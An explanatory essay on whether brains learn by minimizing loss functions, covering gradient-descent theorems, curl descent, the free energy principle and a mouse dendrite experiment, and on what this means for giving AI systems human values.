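# Does the brain optimize a loss function, and what follows for learning human values

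## What would it mean for a brain to optimize something?

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, learn by optimization. A network has many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, an algorithm changes those strengths a little at a time to reduce a single number, the loss. Some neuroscientists think that brains learn similarly, with changes in the connections between neurons tending to reduce some loss or increase reward. Others find this description uninformative, because one can describe almost any process as minimizing something. Others think it is false of the parts of the brain that matter most to how people live.

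The dispute bears on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. What people want is hard to write down. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Quanta Magazine, thinks that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and humans with "an imperfect ability to specify human preferences completely and correctly". But if the brain already has an objective, researchers might be able to read it from the brain and give it to a machine, without anyone having to write it down.

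*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, lists the experiments this idea would need. The idea is attractive partly because a loss function does not depend on the hardware, so in principle engineers could move it from brain tissue to silicon. They could also leave out the drives behind aggression or power-seeking. The survey uses the example of the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that is given the task of making paperclips and turns everything into them, including people. An AI with drives like hunger, which weaken as it satisfies them, would gain less from each additional paperclip.

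Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives another reason to care in *Response to Blake Richards*, a reply to a neuroscientist. A learning algorithm alone determines almost nothing about goals. The game-playing program AlphaZero learns to win at chess under one reward function, but under another it would learn suicide chess, where the goal is the opposite. Similarly, an AI with a perfect copy of the cortex's learning algorithm would lack the human inclination to form friendships or follow norms unless it also had human-like loss functions. This suggests a second alignment project, reproducing the process by which people acquire values instead of extracting the finished values. The prospects of both projects depend on what it means to say that a brain has an objective, and people mean several different things by it.

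### Losses, rewards and utilities

A loss function is a rule that assigns a single number to a system's performance, and learning lowers that number. Many papers call it a cost function or, with the sign reversed, an objective. For example, a learner might guess how sweet a fruit is by multiplying its redness by one adjustable parameter, *w*. If a fruit has redness 2 and sweetness 6, then with *w* = 1 the guess is 2, which is 4 too low. If the loss is the square of the error, it is 16.

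Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would change if *w* rose slightly. Here the slope is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* slightly lowers the loss. The learner raises *w* by a small amount, say 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 1.8. The guess for the same fruit is now 3.6, and the loss has dropped to 5.76. With many parameters, gradient descent changes all of them a little, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

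That direction is hard to find. In a network with many layers, most connections affect the output only through other units, so it is not obvious which ones contributed to a bad result. This is called the credit assignment problem. One could change each connection slightly in turn and see whether the loss falls, but in a large network that takes far too long. Backpropagation, the standard method in AI, calculates all the slopes together by working backwards from the output, layer by layer. For a long time, most researchers thought real neurons could not do anything like this.

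In the fruit example somebody supplies the right answer. Reinforcement learning does without one. The learner acts and receives a reward, a number that reflects how well things are going at that moment but carries no information about what would have been better. The reward function is the rule that determines how much reward each situation yields. Since good moves often pay off late, the learner also keeps an estimate of the future reward to come from a situation, which is its predicted value:

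V = expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The r's are the rewards now, one step later, two steps later and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ = 0.9 and a situation is certain to lead to a single reward of 10 two steps later, its predicted value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. The reward prediction error is the difference between the reward the learner receives or newly expects and the reward it had predicted. The learner uses this error to correct its estimates.

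Utility functions come from the theory of choice and need not involve learning. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent's choices can be described as picking the outcome with the highest number. Someone who takes cake over fruit, fruit over bread and cake over bread acts as if maximizing a function that gives cake 3, fruit 2 and bread 1. This is as-if optimization, because nothing in the person's head has to hold those numbers. For choices between guaranteed outcomes, 30, 2 and 1 would work equally well. The description still rules out some patterns of choice. If the same person also took bread over cake under the same conditions, the preferences would run in a circle and no set of numbers would fit them.

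### Three places for an objective, and human values besides

Natural selection, learning and choosing could each have an objective. Over generations, gene variants that lead to more surviving offspring become more common, so one can treat reproductive fitness as the quantity that natural selection increases. No brain has to represent fitness for this to happen, and fitness would make a poor reward. Adam Marblestone, who worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, explains in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* that the signal would come far too late, since an animal that failed to survive would be dead before it could learn from the failure. On his account, selection instead produced brains with more immediate rewards for food and warmth, and for play and exploration, which help an animal learn things it will need later.

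Learning within a lifetime is a different process and may have different objectives, possibly several. These are whatever the changes in an animal's connections tend to improve. Byrnes regards it as common ground that the brain learns partly by reducing its errors in predicting upcoming sensory input. He thinks the losses that matter for safety are the ones related to reward, because they help determine a person's motivations. This seems right, and talking about "the brain's loss function" in general can obscure it, since even a complete account of what the visual cortex learns to predict might explain very little about what a person wants.

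Choosing, which can take seconds, may also maximize something, but not necessarily the reward that shaped the decider. In the comments under his reply to Richards, Byrnes doubts that humans have a utility function at all. If they do, he says, it must be full of learned abstract concepts, such as one's children having fulfilling lives. He thinks the brain definitely has loss functions, but that the genome has to specify them, and that genetically specified circuits cannot straightforwardly refer to an idea like a fulfilling life. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) denies outright that people are utility maximizers.

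Human values, in the sense that matters for alignment, are what people care about and would stand by on reflection. They need not match any of the three objectives, or predicted value. The part of a reinforcement learner that computes predicted value is called the critic. One participant in a discussion of *Human preferences as RL critic values* was willing to call the critic's output an estimate of how good things are according to the person at that moment, but thought this surprisingly unhelpful for aligning AI with human values.

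A taste for sugar shows that what a brain seeks can differ from what improves fitness. Sugar gave human ancestors energy when food was often scarce, so selection favoured those who sought it out. But seeking sugar only tended to improve fitness, and in a town full of cheap sweets it may reduce fitness instead.

Within a lifetime, sugar is rewarding, and more so to a hungry person. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* notes that water stops being rewarding once thirst is gone, whereas food never completely does, perhaps because the body can store the surplus as fat. The survey also distinguishes the calories, which the body senses internally, from the taste, which may be rewarding partly because it predicts the calories. So "the reward for sugar" is probably more than one signal. With learning, the smell of a bakery comes to predict reward too.

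Now the person walks past that bakery at four in the afternoon and chooses cake over an apple. An observer could record the choice and assign cake the higher utility. But the person values health and would gladly be rid of the craving.

Suppose an engineer wanted to build an assistant that served this person's objective. An assistant that maximized reproductive fitness would mostly ignore the cake and the person's own plans. One that maximized food reward would bring something sweet whenever the person was hungry, and one that relied on the person's past choices would order more cake. Only an assistant that served the person's values would help the person eat less of it. The concern for health may also be a product of reward, through parental approval or the memory of feeling ill, but that would explain where the concern came from without settling what the assistant should do about the cake.

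### Where the modern claim comes from

Much of the current debate starts from three hypotheses in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016). The first is that the brain optimizes loss functions, meaning that neurons in an area can change their connections to get better at whatever the loss function defines as their role. The second is that these loss functions differ between brain areas and change as the brain develops. The third is that the optimization takes place inside a structure that exists before learning begins, with specialized systems for jobs such as storing memories and routing information.

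Marblestone and colleagues knew that the first hypothesis could be trivial. A falling stone can be described as minimizing a quantity called the action, even though it isn't learning. They therefore tied the hypothesis to two claims about the brain's machinery. The first is that the brain can solve credit assignment through many layers, adjusting each neuron to improve a global result. The second is that it has mechanisms that specify exactly which loss functions its networks reduce, and that evolution has tuned these to the animal's needs. Either claim could turn out to be false, so the hypothesis is not trivial when tied to them.

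The second hypothesis is a problem for anyone hoping to read out a single objective. One of its main illustrations is a computer model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues, which learns to recognize hands without any labelled pictures. The model begins with a crude built-in detector for things that move other things. It treats whatever the detector picks out as likely examples of hands, and learns from them what hands look like and which bodies they belong to. It then uses the hands and a face detector to learn where people are looking, assuming that people tend to look at hands. The model needs the crude detector mainly to start learning. If human development works like this, "the brain's loss function" does not refer to a single function, and measurements on an adult could miss training signals that shaped the brain in infancy.

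Marblestone and colleagues also distinguished loss functions from functions that predict an animal's total future reward. They thought the reward-predicting functions were important but only part of the explanation. Their proposal is therefore about learning and does not imply that people maximize anything when they make choices.

As for evidence, they pointed out that human movement sometimes comes close to the theoretical optimum, and they collected a range of proposed circuits through which neurons might approximate backpropagation. This supports the view that a brain could optimize loss functions. It is much weaker support for the view that brains do, and the paper is candid about the gap. It describes four kinds of test, none of which anyone had carried far by 2016:

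- Guess the loss function, train a simulated network on it, and compare the result with recordings from real neurons. Researchers had only begun to do this.
- Track the strengths of many connections during learning and check that they move mostly "downhill" on the supposed loss, with little circling. Nobody could monitor enough connections.
- Disturb a circuit that has finished learning and see whether it returns to the optimum. This was starting to become feasible in areas that control movement.
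- Stimulate the pathways that carry error signals, so as to impose a loss function of the experimenter's choosing. For this one must first know which pathways those are.

The authors also conceded that it was far from established which brain processes come from optimization, which from other kinds of self-organization, and which from genetic wiring.

Three years later, Blake Richards, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) argued in *A Deep Learning Framework for Neuroscience* that neuroscientists should make more use of three components when they explain the brain. These are an objective function, a learning rule (the procedure that turns errors into changed connections) and an architecture (the layout of units and connections). Engineers choose all three when they build a neural network, and the network's computations emerge in training instead of being designed directly. The proposal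 is advice on what to look for, so it does not specify which loss any given brain area reduces, and no single experiment could refute it. The advice is good if explanations in these terms turn out to predict more than their rivals do.

The division is still used, and *Beyond the reducing valve* adds training data as a fourth component. This makes sense because the same network with the same loss will learn different things from different experience. The paper also cites a large comparison in which models with quite different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations about equally well. This is a problem of identifiability, because even if a brain reduces a definite loss function, the available data may not let researchers tell which one it is.

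One response is to infer the objective from neural recordings instead of guessing it. *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* (Chalk, Tkacik and Marre, 2021) does this by adapting inverse reinforcement learning, which normally infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions. The adapted method uses the responses of neurons in place of behaviour and searches for the reward function that those responses would serve best. It can propose an objective for a circuit and predict how the circuit should adapt when conditions change. But because the method assumes that the responses are optimal for something, its result is not in itself evidence that the circuit optimizes anything.

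Marblestone still thinks loss functions are the neglected part of the subject. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the idea that the cortex runs a universal learning algorithm. Marblestone suggested that each area might learn to predict any part of its input from any other part, but said "no one knows" what the cortex actually learns to do.

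## Can every learning system be described as minimizing a loss?

Marblestone and colleagues tied their first hypothesis to specific mechanisms because they feared it might otherwise be trivial. A later theorem largely justifies this fear. In *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) proved that if a system gets better at something in small enough steps, its learning can almost always be described as a kind of gradient descent. So saying that a brain area learns by gradient descent may add very little to saying that it learns.

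### Why improvement is enough

Take a system with adjustable parameters, such as the strengths of its connections, and a loss that depends on them. Let *g* be the update, meaning the list of changes that the system makes to its parameters at some moment. Let *d* be the downhill direction, which is the negative gradient of the loss. Plain gradient descent makes *g* a small multiple of *d*. The brain's learning rules may well do something else, but the loss still falls, for small steps, whenever *g* and *d* have a positive inner product. (To get the inner product, written d·g, multiply the matching entries of the two lists and add up the results. It is positive when the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees.)

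By the theorem, whenever d·g is positive, there is a symmetric, positive definite matrix M for which Mg = d. A matrix is a grid of numbers that converts one list of numbers into another, and a positive definite matrix never turns a direction through 90 degrees or more. M has an inverse, M⁻¹, which is also positive definite, so the update g equals M⁻¹ times the negative gradient d. Mathematicians call this natural gradient descent.

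Which direction is steepest depends on how one measures distance. On a hillside, the steepest direction is the one that loses the most height per metre. If one measures distance by effort instead, and walking east is harder than walking north, the steepest direction shifts towards the north–south line. The matrix M encodes a measure of distance, or metric. Any update that lowers the loss is the steepest one under some metric.

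Shoji and colleagues build the matrix like this:

M = ddᵀ / (d·g) + u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ + …

Here ddᵀ is the matrix that turns any list *v* into *d* multiplied by the number d·v. The u's are directions at right angles to *g*, enough of them to cover every such direction. When M acts on *g*, the *d* term gives d × (d·g) / (d·g) = d, and the u terms give zero because each u is at right angles to *g*. So Mg = d, as required.

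M is also positive definite. For any nonzero *v*, v·Mv = (d·v)²/(d·g) + (u₁·v)² + (u₂·v)² + …, and no term is negative. If every term were zero, *v* would be perpendicular to *d* and to every u. Being perpendicular to every u would make *v* a multiple of *g*, which can't be perpendicular to *d* because d·g is positive.

For example, suppose a system has two parameters, *x* and *y*, and its rule changes *x* at the rate −x − y and *y* at the rate x − y, so that they spiral in towards (0, 0). This is not plain gradient descent on any loss, because that would require the effect of *y* on the rate of change of *x* to equal the effect of *x* on the rate of change of *y*, and here one is −1 and the other is +1. But the rule does lower the loss L = ½(x² + y²), which has its minimum at (0, 0) and changes at the rate x(−x − y) + y(x − y) = −(x² + y²).

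At the point (1, 0), the update is g = (−1, 1) and the downhill direction is d = (−1, 0), so d·g = 1. The direction u = (1, 1) is at right angles to g. The matrix ddᵀ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and uuᵀ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). Their sum M has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying g by M gives (2 × −1 + 1 × 1, 1 × −1 + 1 × 1) = (−1, 0), which is the downhill direction d.

At (0, 1) the same recipe gives a different matrix, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). No single matrix works everywhere on this spiral, so the metric has to change as the system moves. The theorem allows this, which leaves a lot of freedom in choosing M. For a network with 1,000 connections, M has 500,500 independent entries at each moment to fit only 1,000 changes.

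The result also covers random updates that help on average, again if they are small, and rules that sometimes make things worse, as long as the loss is lower at the end of some fixed period. In that case, the loss averaged over the period falls steadily. Shoji and colleagues applied the result to feedback alignment, a substitute for backpropagation that sends errors back through fixed random connections. They trained a small network this way to recognize handwritten digits, and calculated the metric that relates its updates to those of backpropagation. They conjecture that any sequence of updates that improves performance overall can be described this way, and they think their findings support the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning. One could also conclude that "gradient descent", in this broad sense, means little more than "improvement".

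### One learning rule, many losses

The theorem assumes that somebody has already chosen the loss. A neuroscientist would have to infer the loss from the learning, which is hard because the same learning can lower more than one loss. For example, the spiral also lowers K = ½(x² + 2y²), a loss that gives errors in *y* twice the weight. K changes at the rate −x² + xy − 2y², which equals −(x − y/2)² − (7/4)y² and so is negative everywhere except at (0, 0).

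L and K are both lowest at (0, 0) but rank other states differently. At (1.2, 0) both losses are 0.72, while at (0, 1) L is 0.5 and K is 1. So (0, 1) is better than (1.2, 0) under L and worse under K. Someone who knew the learning rule at every point still could not tell which ranking was the system's own.

Bredenberg (2022), in *Normative theories of synaptic plasticity for representation and perceptual discrimination*, proves a related result, that researchers can't identify a unique objective from either a circuit's trained connections or its update rule. If the trained connections minimize some loss L, they also minimize e raised to the power L, and any other function that always rises when L rises. An update rule that lowers L lowers all of those functions too.

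On its own, this ambiguity is fairly mild. All of Bredenberg's alternatives rank states in the same order, much as the utilities 30, 2 and 1 describe the same choices as 3, 2 and 1. The spiral is worse, because L and K rank states differently. Anyone hoping to copy a brain's objective into a machine would need to know how it trades one kind of error against another, and the learning rule may leave exactly this open. (Inferring rewards from behaviour runs into a similar problem.)

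The ambiguity also affects actual theories. Some neuroscientists have proposed that certain changes in connections serve to keep excitation and inhibition in balance. Others think this balance is a by-product of learning to predict sensory input. Bredenberg suggests treating a learning rule as serving a whole family of objectives. On this view, picking one of them "reflects the predilections of the theorist, not the system". This seems right when the learning rule is the only evidence, but other evidence can narrow the family.

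### Learning that goes in circles

Some changes do not reduce any loss. Suppose *x* changes at the rate −*y* and *y* at the rate *x*. The parameters travel round a circle and return to where they started. Any function of *x* and *y* has the same value at the end of the circle as at the start, so it cannot have decreased the whole way round. At (1, 0) the update is (0, 1), which is at right angles to the downhill direction of L, and the formula for M would require dividing by zero.

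Near this limit the description still exists, but it is less like plain gradient descent. If we add a slight inward drift to the rotation, so that *x* changes at the rate −0.01x − y and *y* at the rate x − 0.01y, L falls very slowly and the theorem applies. We can measure the difference from plain gradient descent by the ratio between the most and the least that M stretches any direction. Plain gradient descent needs a ratio of 1, the original spiral about 6, and the slow spiral about 40,000. Shoji and colleagues suggest using the inverse of this ratio to measure how similar an update is to the gradient. This seems more useful than knowing only that a description exists.

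Their theorem also has a version for losses that change over time, which treats time as an extra parameter. The limit disappears in this version, because minus the reading on a clock is a time-dependent loss that every system reduces, including the pure rotation. Nobody would propose this loss as the objective of a brain area, but it shows that whether a system can be described as minimizing a loss depends heavily on what counts as a loss.

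Real neurons might produce some rotation. Many connections strengthen when the neurons at both ends are active together (Hebbian plasticity), but others weaken under the same conditions. In *Curl Descent*, Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025) studied networks that follow gradient descent, except that the outgoing connections of some neurons change in the opposite direction.

In the simplest case, two connections in a row have strengths *a* and *b*, and the task is to make their product equal 1. Under gradient descent, *a* changes at the rate b(1 − ab) and *b* at the rate a(1 − ab). Reversing the sign of the rule for *b*, so that it changes at the rate −a(1 − ab), keeps a² + b² constant, so the point (a, b) can only move around a circle. If *a* starts at 1 and *b* at 2, they settle at about 0.46 and 2.19, whose product is 1. If both start at 0.5, they circle forever, because their product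 can't exceed 0.25 and so never reaches 1.

In larger networks, the outcome depends on the network's shape and on which connections have the reversed rule. Ninou and colleagues analysed linear networks with one hidden layer, a layer of units between input and output. When they reversed the rule for some of the connections leading into the hidden layer, good solutions stayed stable only if that layer was more than about three times as large as the input. Otherwise learning became chaotic and performance collapsed. Reversing the rule between the hidden layer and the output did less harm. Depending on the network's shape, good solutions could stay stable with up to half of these connections reversed. Even when they became unstable, learning often led to other solutions with low error.

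Reversals sometimes helped. In a nonlinear network with 1,010 connections, reversing a single connection made learning faster than gradient descent. This is probably because the reversed connection can temporarily increase the loss, moving the network out of nearly flat regions where gradient descent gets stuck. These were small networks on artificial tasks, and it is unclear how often real circuits would benefit.

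Ninou and colleagues present curl descent as learning that is not gradient descent on any objective, which is correct under the ordinary measure of distance. They also point out that the theorem of Shoji and colleagues does not cover weights that circle forever. But the theorem should apply wherever a curl-descent network improves steadily, given a suitably distorted measure of distance, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. Together they make some experiments harder to interpret, because a circuit may be getting better at its task even when its connections change in the "wrong" direction, so improvement alone does not show that the connections are following the gradient.

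### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has made the most general claim of this kind. According to his free energy principle, the perception, learning and action of every organism can be described as minimizing a single quantity, variational free energy.

This quantity depends on a generative model, which is a set of probabilities for how hidden causes in the world produce what the organism senses. The less probable an input is under the model, the greater its "surprise", defined as minus the logarithm of its probability. To calculate surprise exactly, an organism would have to consider every possible cause of the input, which is usually too hard. Free energy is easier to calculate and is never lower than surprise, so an organism can reduce it as a substitute. *Forced Friends*, a critique of the principle, gives the formula:

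F = Σ q(w) log [q(w) / p(w)] + Σ q(w) log [1 / p(x|w)]

Here *x* is the input and the w's are its possible causes. The model assigns each cause a prior probability p(w), and the organism now assigns it probability q(w). The left-hand sum measures how far the organism's beliefs have moved from the prior, and the right-hand sum measures how badly they explain the input.

For example, suppose the model assigns rain a probability of 20%, and makes the pavement 90% likely to be wet if it has rained and 10% likely otherwise. The overall probability of a wet pavement is then 26%, and its surprise is 1.35. If an organism sees a wet pavement and keeps its belief in rain at 20%, its free energy is 1.86. If it becomes certain that it has rained, its free energy is 1.71. The minimum is 1.35, at a belief of 69%, which is the probability given by Bayes' rule. An organism can also reduce free energy by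 acting, because its actions change what it senses.

Some of the mathematical support comes from work on artificial networks. Isomura and Friston's *Reverse engineering neural networks to characterise their cost functions* considers a class of networks in which neural activity and changes in connections both reduce the same loss. It shows that this loss is equivalent to variational free energy under some generative model, with the neurons' firing thresholds acting as prior beliefs. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* (Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston, 2022) extends the result to networks that act on their surroundings. The 2022 paper also appeals to the complete class theorem from statistics, which roughly guarantees that for any sensible decision rule and loss, the rule is the best one under some prior beliefs.

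With these results, one can work out from the equations of such a network which hidden causes it is set up to detect. But the results assume that one loss governs both activity and learning, so they cannot be evidence that the brain has such a loss. The account also fits a network that performs badly as easily as one that performs well, because one can describe the poor performer as minimizing free energy under unsuitable prior beliefs.

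Critics object that the principle excludes nothing. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* calls it "a theory that explains everything and, therefore, nothing", and denies that it has ever produced a new, testable prediction about brain or behaviour. Byrnes, in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, calls it an "unfalsifiable tautology". He objects to it as a theory of the whole brain, including the brainstem circuit that regulates heart rate. He makes an exception for a narrower hypothesis, which could be true or false, that the cortex and the thalamus, a structure closely connected to it, perform calculations in which variational free energy appears.

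A common defence of the free energy principle is that nobody should expect to falsify a principle. *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) describes the usual analogy with the principle of least action in physics. A physicist writes down a formula, called the Lagrangian, for a particular system, and the principle then yields the system's laws of motion. If the predictions fail, the physicist blames the Lagrangian, not the principle. *Forced Friends* rejects the analogy. Even if one accepts it, one can test only the generative model proposed for a particular circuit.

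*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* grants that some of his criticisms are valid but finds none strong enough to justify abandoning the principle. It also predicts that the associated theory of action will fail as a general theory of agency but remain useful, as Newtonian mechanics has. Friston's own wording is sometimes cautious. His *The Physics of ‘As If’* argues that organisms may reduce the complexity of their models in such a way that it "looks as if" they are making simplifying approximations. Describing optimization in this as-if way does not require anything in the brain to represent free energy.

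The best reply to the critics is an experiment by Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), reported in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*. They accept that the principle can arguably describe any data, and that fitting it to data is therefore not enough, so they tested whether a particular model could predict data it had not been fitted to.

Researchers grew cortical neurons from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes and stimulated them through 32 of the electrodes. Two hidden sources, each switching randomly on and off, determined the pulses. Half of the stimulating electrodes followed source 1 with a probability of 75% and source 2 with a probability of 25%, and the other half did the reverse. Over 100 sessions, many of the neurons came to respond mainly to one source or the other.

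The researchers fitted their model to the first 10 sessions and used it to predict the other 90. Their error in predicting the connection strengths, compared with strengths estimated from the recordings, stayed below 4% through the last session. This is a squared error, so the strengths could be off by up to about 20% overall. The model also predicted more than 80% of the neurons' responses in session 100. When the researchers changed how thoroughly the two sources were mixed, the connections still changed in ways that reduced the free energy the model gave for the new mixture.

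The predictions could have failed, and they succeeded, but this supports the specific model much more than the general principle. The researchers inferred the connection strengths by fitting the same kind of model to the responses, rather than measuring them directly. The model's learning rule combines Hebbian plasticity with a term that keeps activity stable, so someone who wrote down the same equations without mentioning free energy would have made the same predictions.

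### What makes the claim informative

A proposed loss should be simpler than the behaviour it is meant to explain. Bredenberg imagines a theorist who says that a circuit's goal is to do exactly what experimenters observe it doing. This loss fits the observations perfectly but explains nothing. The theorem of Shoji and colleagues can lead to the same problem, because a theorist can choose a different metric at every step. If the theorist commits in advance to a short formula for the loss and a fixed metric, the data can contradict the proposal.

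The loss should also predict learning under conditions that weren't used to choose it. L and K fit the spiral equally well, but suppose an experimenter now requires *x* and *y* to add up to 1. A system that minimizes L under this constraint will settle at (½, ½), and one that minimizes K will settle at (⅔, ⅓). A system that keeps following the original spiral rule as far as the constraint allows will end up at (0, 1), which minimizes neither. In that case, both losses described the original learning correctly but did not predict what the system would do under the constraint. Few theories of learning in the brain have been tested this way. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, report rapid growth in theoretical work on what changes in synapses are for, with relatively little experimental confirmation.

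Finally, something in the brain should carry the information that the loss requires, and disrupting it should change learning in the way the theory predicts. Bredenberg gives the example of REINFORCE, a learning rule in which each connection changes according to how random fluctuations in a neuron's activity correlate with a reward signal that the brain broadcasts widely. If a circuit learns this way, silencing the source of the signal should block learning. That result would rule out theories in which the circuit needs no feedback, though it would not prove that the circuit uses REINFORCE.

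The disruption has to be specific. In the rat-neuron experiment, drugs that made the neurons more excitable impaired learning, and so did drugs that made them less excitable. The model predicted this, since both changes correspond to faulty prior beliefs, but many other theories would also predict that neurons learn badly when a drug upsets their normal activity. It would be stronger evidence if reversing an error signal made the connections change in the opposite direction.

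A disruption with no apparent effect is also hard to interpret. In Bredenberg's simulations of decision-making, a network with two parallel circuits could lose part of one and still choose accurately, although its reaction times changed. Other networks lost accuracy at first but relearned the task much faster than they had originally learned it. An experimenter who tested only accuracy, or tested only after relearning, could wrongly conclude that the silenced neurons had played no part.

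## Does the cortex learn by reducing a loss, and which one?

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, supports much of what people learn to perceive and do. One can describe almost any successful learning as a kind of gradient descent, so showing that cortical circuits improve isn't enough to show that they learn by reducing a loss. Stronger evidence would be a signal that gives each cortical neuron the information it needs to reduce a loss. In February 2026, researchers at MIT published the most direct evidence so far for such a signal. Their experiment doesn't settle which algorithm the cortex uses, or which loss it reduces when nobody has chosen one for it.

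### What backpropagation needs

Suppose a network has one input, two hidden units, A and B, and one output. The input is 1 and reaches both hidden units through connections of strength 1, so each has an activity of 1. A's connection to the output has strength 2 and B's has strength −1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1. If the right answer is 3 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is (3 − 1)² = 4.

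Backpropagation begins with the slope of the loss at the output, 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. Multiplying this by the strength of each outgoing connection gives the slope for each hidden unit, which is −4 × 2 = −8 for A and −4 × −1 = 4 for B. So the loss would fall if A were more active or B less active. To get the slope for a connection, the algorithm multiplies the slope for the unit it leads to by the activity of the unit it comes from. That gives −8 and 4 for the connections into A and B, and −4 for both connections out of them. Subtracting 0.05 times its slope from each connection's strength changes the incoming connections to 1.4 and 0.8, and the outgoing ones to 2.2 and −0.8. The output rises to 2.44 and the loss falls to 0.31.

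In a deeper network, the multiplication continues backwards through every layer, so a single sweep solves the whole credit assignment problem. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (Galloni, Peddada and colleagues, 2025) explains why this would be difficult for real neurons.

One difficulty is that backpropagation needs symmetric return connections. To find A's slope, the algorithm used the strength of A's connection to the output. But a synapse, the junction between two neurons, carries signals in one direction, so the error would have to return through a different synapse of the same strength. Whenever one synapse changed, the other would have to change to match.

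Backpropagation also works in separate phases, with the network first producing an answer and only then sending errors back. Cortical neurons constantly send and receive signals in both directions, so errors coming down could mix with sensory signals coming up.

Finally, each unit needs its own error, with its own size and sign. A needs −8 and B needs 4, but a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so its firing rate cannot directly represent A's error. The resulting changes can also turn a positive connection negative, whereas real synapses do not switch between exciting and inhibiting.

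The objection about return connections is weaker than it once seemed. Feedback alignment can train small networks even though its return connections are random. In simulations by Galloni and colleagues, learning also remained effective when the upward and downward connections started at unrelated strengths and changed independently.

A brain could instead do without individual errors and, as in REINFORCE, keep random variations that come before a good result. In the example, suppose both incoming connections randomly rise from 1 to 1.1. The output rises to 1.1 and the loss falls from 4 to 3.61. A single signal that the loss fell would reinforce both changes, even though the change to B by itself would have raised the loss. Such mistakes average out over many trials, but the number of trials needed grows with the number of connections.

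García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2025), in *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, argue that the brain learns in roughly this way, with random variation in neural activity providing the exploration and chemicals such as dopamine carrying the feedback. They point out that engineers have recently trained networks with up to a billion connections without backpropagation. This supports their view less than it seems to, because those engineers tested the effect of each connection separately, using many processors in parallel, and a brain can't run many copies of itself on the same problem.

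These accounts make different predictions about neurons like A and B, which affect the result in opposite directions. A broadcast message would reach both neurons in the same form, while backpropagation would need to send them opposite signals.

### An experiment with a known reward function

To test this, a researcher has to know which neurons should become more active and which less, and in ordinary learning nobody knows that. In an account by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Valerio Francioni, who led the MIT experiment with Mark Harnett, used piano lessons to explain the problem. A recording of a student's brain might show activity changing as their playing improved, but not which neurons to stimulate to make them play better.

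Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* by choosing each neuron's contribution themselves. The preprint's current version appeared in January 2025, and Nature published the final study in February 2026.

The researchers selected eight or ten neurons in each of six mice and randomly divided each mouse's neurons into two equal groups, P+ and P−. All were pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, in the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain. A microscope tracked their activity through a fluorescent protein, and a computer subtracted the average activity of P− from that of P+. The difference controlled the angle of a striped pattern on a screen in front of the mouse, with more P+ activity turning the stripes towards the horizontal and more P− activity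 turning them away from it.

The thirsty mice got a drop of sugar water if the stripes reached the horizontal within 28 seconds. The researchers set the target so that a mouse's normal activity would reach it about half the time. The mice then succeeded an average of 63% of the time over the first eight days and 80% over the next six, according to the preprint. They improved mainly by quieting their P− neurons, while P+ activity held steady. Because the two groups were intermingled and started out equally active, a mouse could not solve the task just by becoming more alert.

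The researchers looked for teaching signals in the apical dendrite, a long branch that runs from a pyramidal neuron's cell body towards the surface of the cortex. Feedback from other areas tends to arrive at its far end, while sensory input tends to arrive near the cell body. Theorists had proposed that this spatial separation lets the cortex learn without separate phases.

When a pyramidal neuron fires, the cell body and the dendrite usually light up together, and larger events in one go with larger events in the other. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a line to this relationship and measured the residual, which is how far each dendritic event fell above or below the line. For example, if cell-body events of a certain size usually come with dendritic events of size 10, and one comes with a dendritic event of size 13, the residual is +3. The residual indicates input to the dendrite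 that the cell body's activity does not account for.

The residuals contained signal as well as noise. In roughly a fifth of 466 neurons, the activity of surrounding cells over the previous two seconds helped predict them. For those neurons, a classifier correctly predicted whether the next dendritic event would be unusually large or small 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The residuals of many neurons together also carried information about whether a trial would succeed, even in the two seconds before the outcome.

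The researchers then tested whether the two groups of neurons received opposite signals. While the stripes were moving towards the target, the average residual was 0.005 standard deviations in P+ neurons and −0.14 in P− neurons. While the stripes were moving away, it was −0.10 in P+ and 0.05 in P−. A single broadcast signal would have shifted both groups in the same direction. The groups differed by only about 0.15 standard deviations, but the pattern appeared in all six mice. It also remained when the researchers looked only at neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations.

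To find out whether learning depends on these signals, the researchers used light to activate inhibitory cells near the surface of the cortex in a second set of mice. These cells suppress apical dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared, and the mice hardly improved:

| | Normal dendrites | Suppressed dendrites |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy on the outcome, just after it | 63% | 48% |
| Classifier's accuracy on the outcome, just before it | 57% | 54% |
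| Mice's success rate, days 1–8 | 63% | 51% |
| Mice's success rate, days 9–14 | 80% | 56% |

Guessing would give about 50% in every row, and none of the results with suppressed dendrites differed reliably from chance.

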